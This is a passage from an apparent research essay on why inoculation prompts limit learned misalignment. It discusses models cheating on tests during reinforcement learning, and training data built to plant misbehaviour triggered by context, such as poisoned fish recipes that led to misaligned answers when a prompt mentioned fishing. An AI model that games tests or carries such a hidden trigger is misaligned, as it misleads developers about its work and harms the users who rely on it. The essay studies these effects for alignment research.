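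A model that cheats can therefore earn one reward for passing the tests and another for admitting how it passed. This is odd if a reward is praise for the model as a whole, but it makes sense if each reward is a verdict on a separate piece of text. Rewarding the admission doesn't discourage cheating, although a developer who learns of the cheating can act on it.

### A message or just a context

The experiments suggest that inoculation does not depend on approval, even though it looks like forgiveness, as if the trainer had told the model that this particular cheat was allowed. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" hardly expresses approval, yet it limited misalignment in all three of Tan and colleagues' cases. They also trained a model to speak Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob". Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as "You always speak in Spanish" for keeping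 Spanish from spreading, although the name only makes Spanish more likely and gives the model no permission or reason to speak it.

Approval isn't enough by itself, either. Jose and Stastny used documents to teach a model to approve of cheating, and it became more misaligned when it learned to cheat. The same message helped when it was in the prompt next to the cheat.

Models can also tie bad behaviour to a context that contains no message about whether that behaviour is acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

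Context alone could therefore explain much of what inoculation does, provided that context includes what the words mean. If any fixed phrase were enough, Tan and colleagues' placebo would have worked, but it failed. The better explanation is that an instruction works when its meaning leads the model to expect the behaviour, so that training on it does less to change how the model acts elsewhere. This doesn't require the model to regard the reward as praise, or to have any view about what the trainer thinks of the behaviour.

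The selection view does need some care. The reward is still only a multiplier, but what it strengthens depends on the prompt, so choosing rewards well also requires considering the prompts. The praise view is right that what an act seems to imply about the learner can affect what the learner becomes, but that implication comes from the text around the act, not from the reward.

The comparison with the day-care centres also fails once the fine is removed. Lateness stayed high afterwards, as if the parents had permanently changed their idea of what a teacher's time was for. Inoculation depends on the behaviour stopping when the instruction is removed. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the behaviour still appears under prompts similar to that instruction.

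Nobody has yet cleanly separated the effect of approving of cheating from the effect of expecting it. A researcher could write two instructions that make a model cheat equally often before training. One would say that cheating is welcome in this exercise, and the other would say that cheating is wicked but the model does it anyway. If both protected the model equally well after reinforcement learning, including on prompts that resemble the training ones, approval would add nothing. If only the welcoming instruction worked, that would be better evidence that a model can learn from what a trainer says about a reward.
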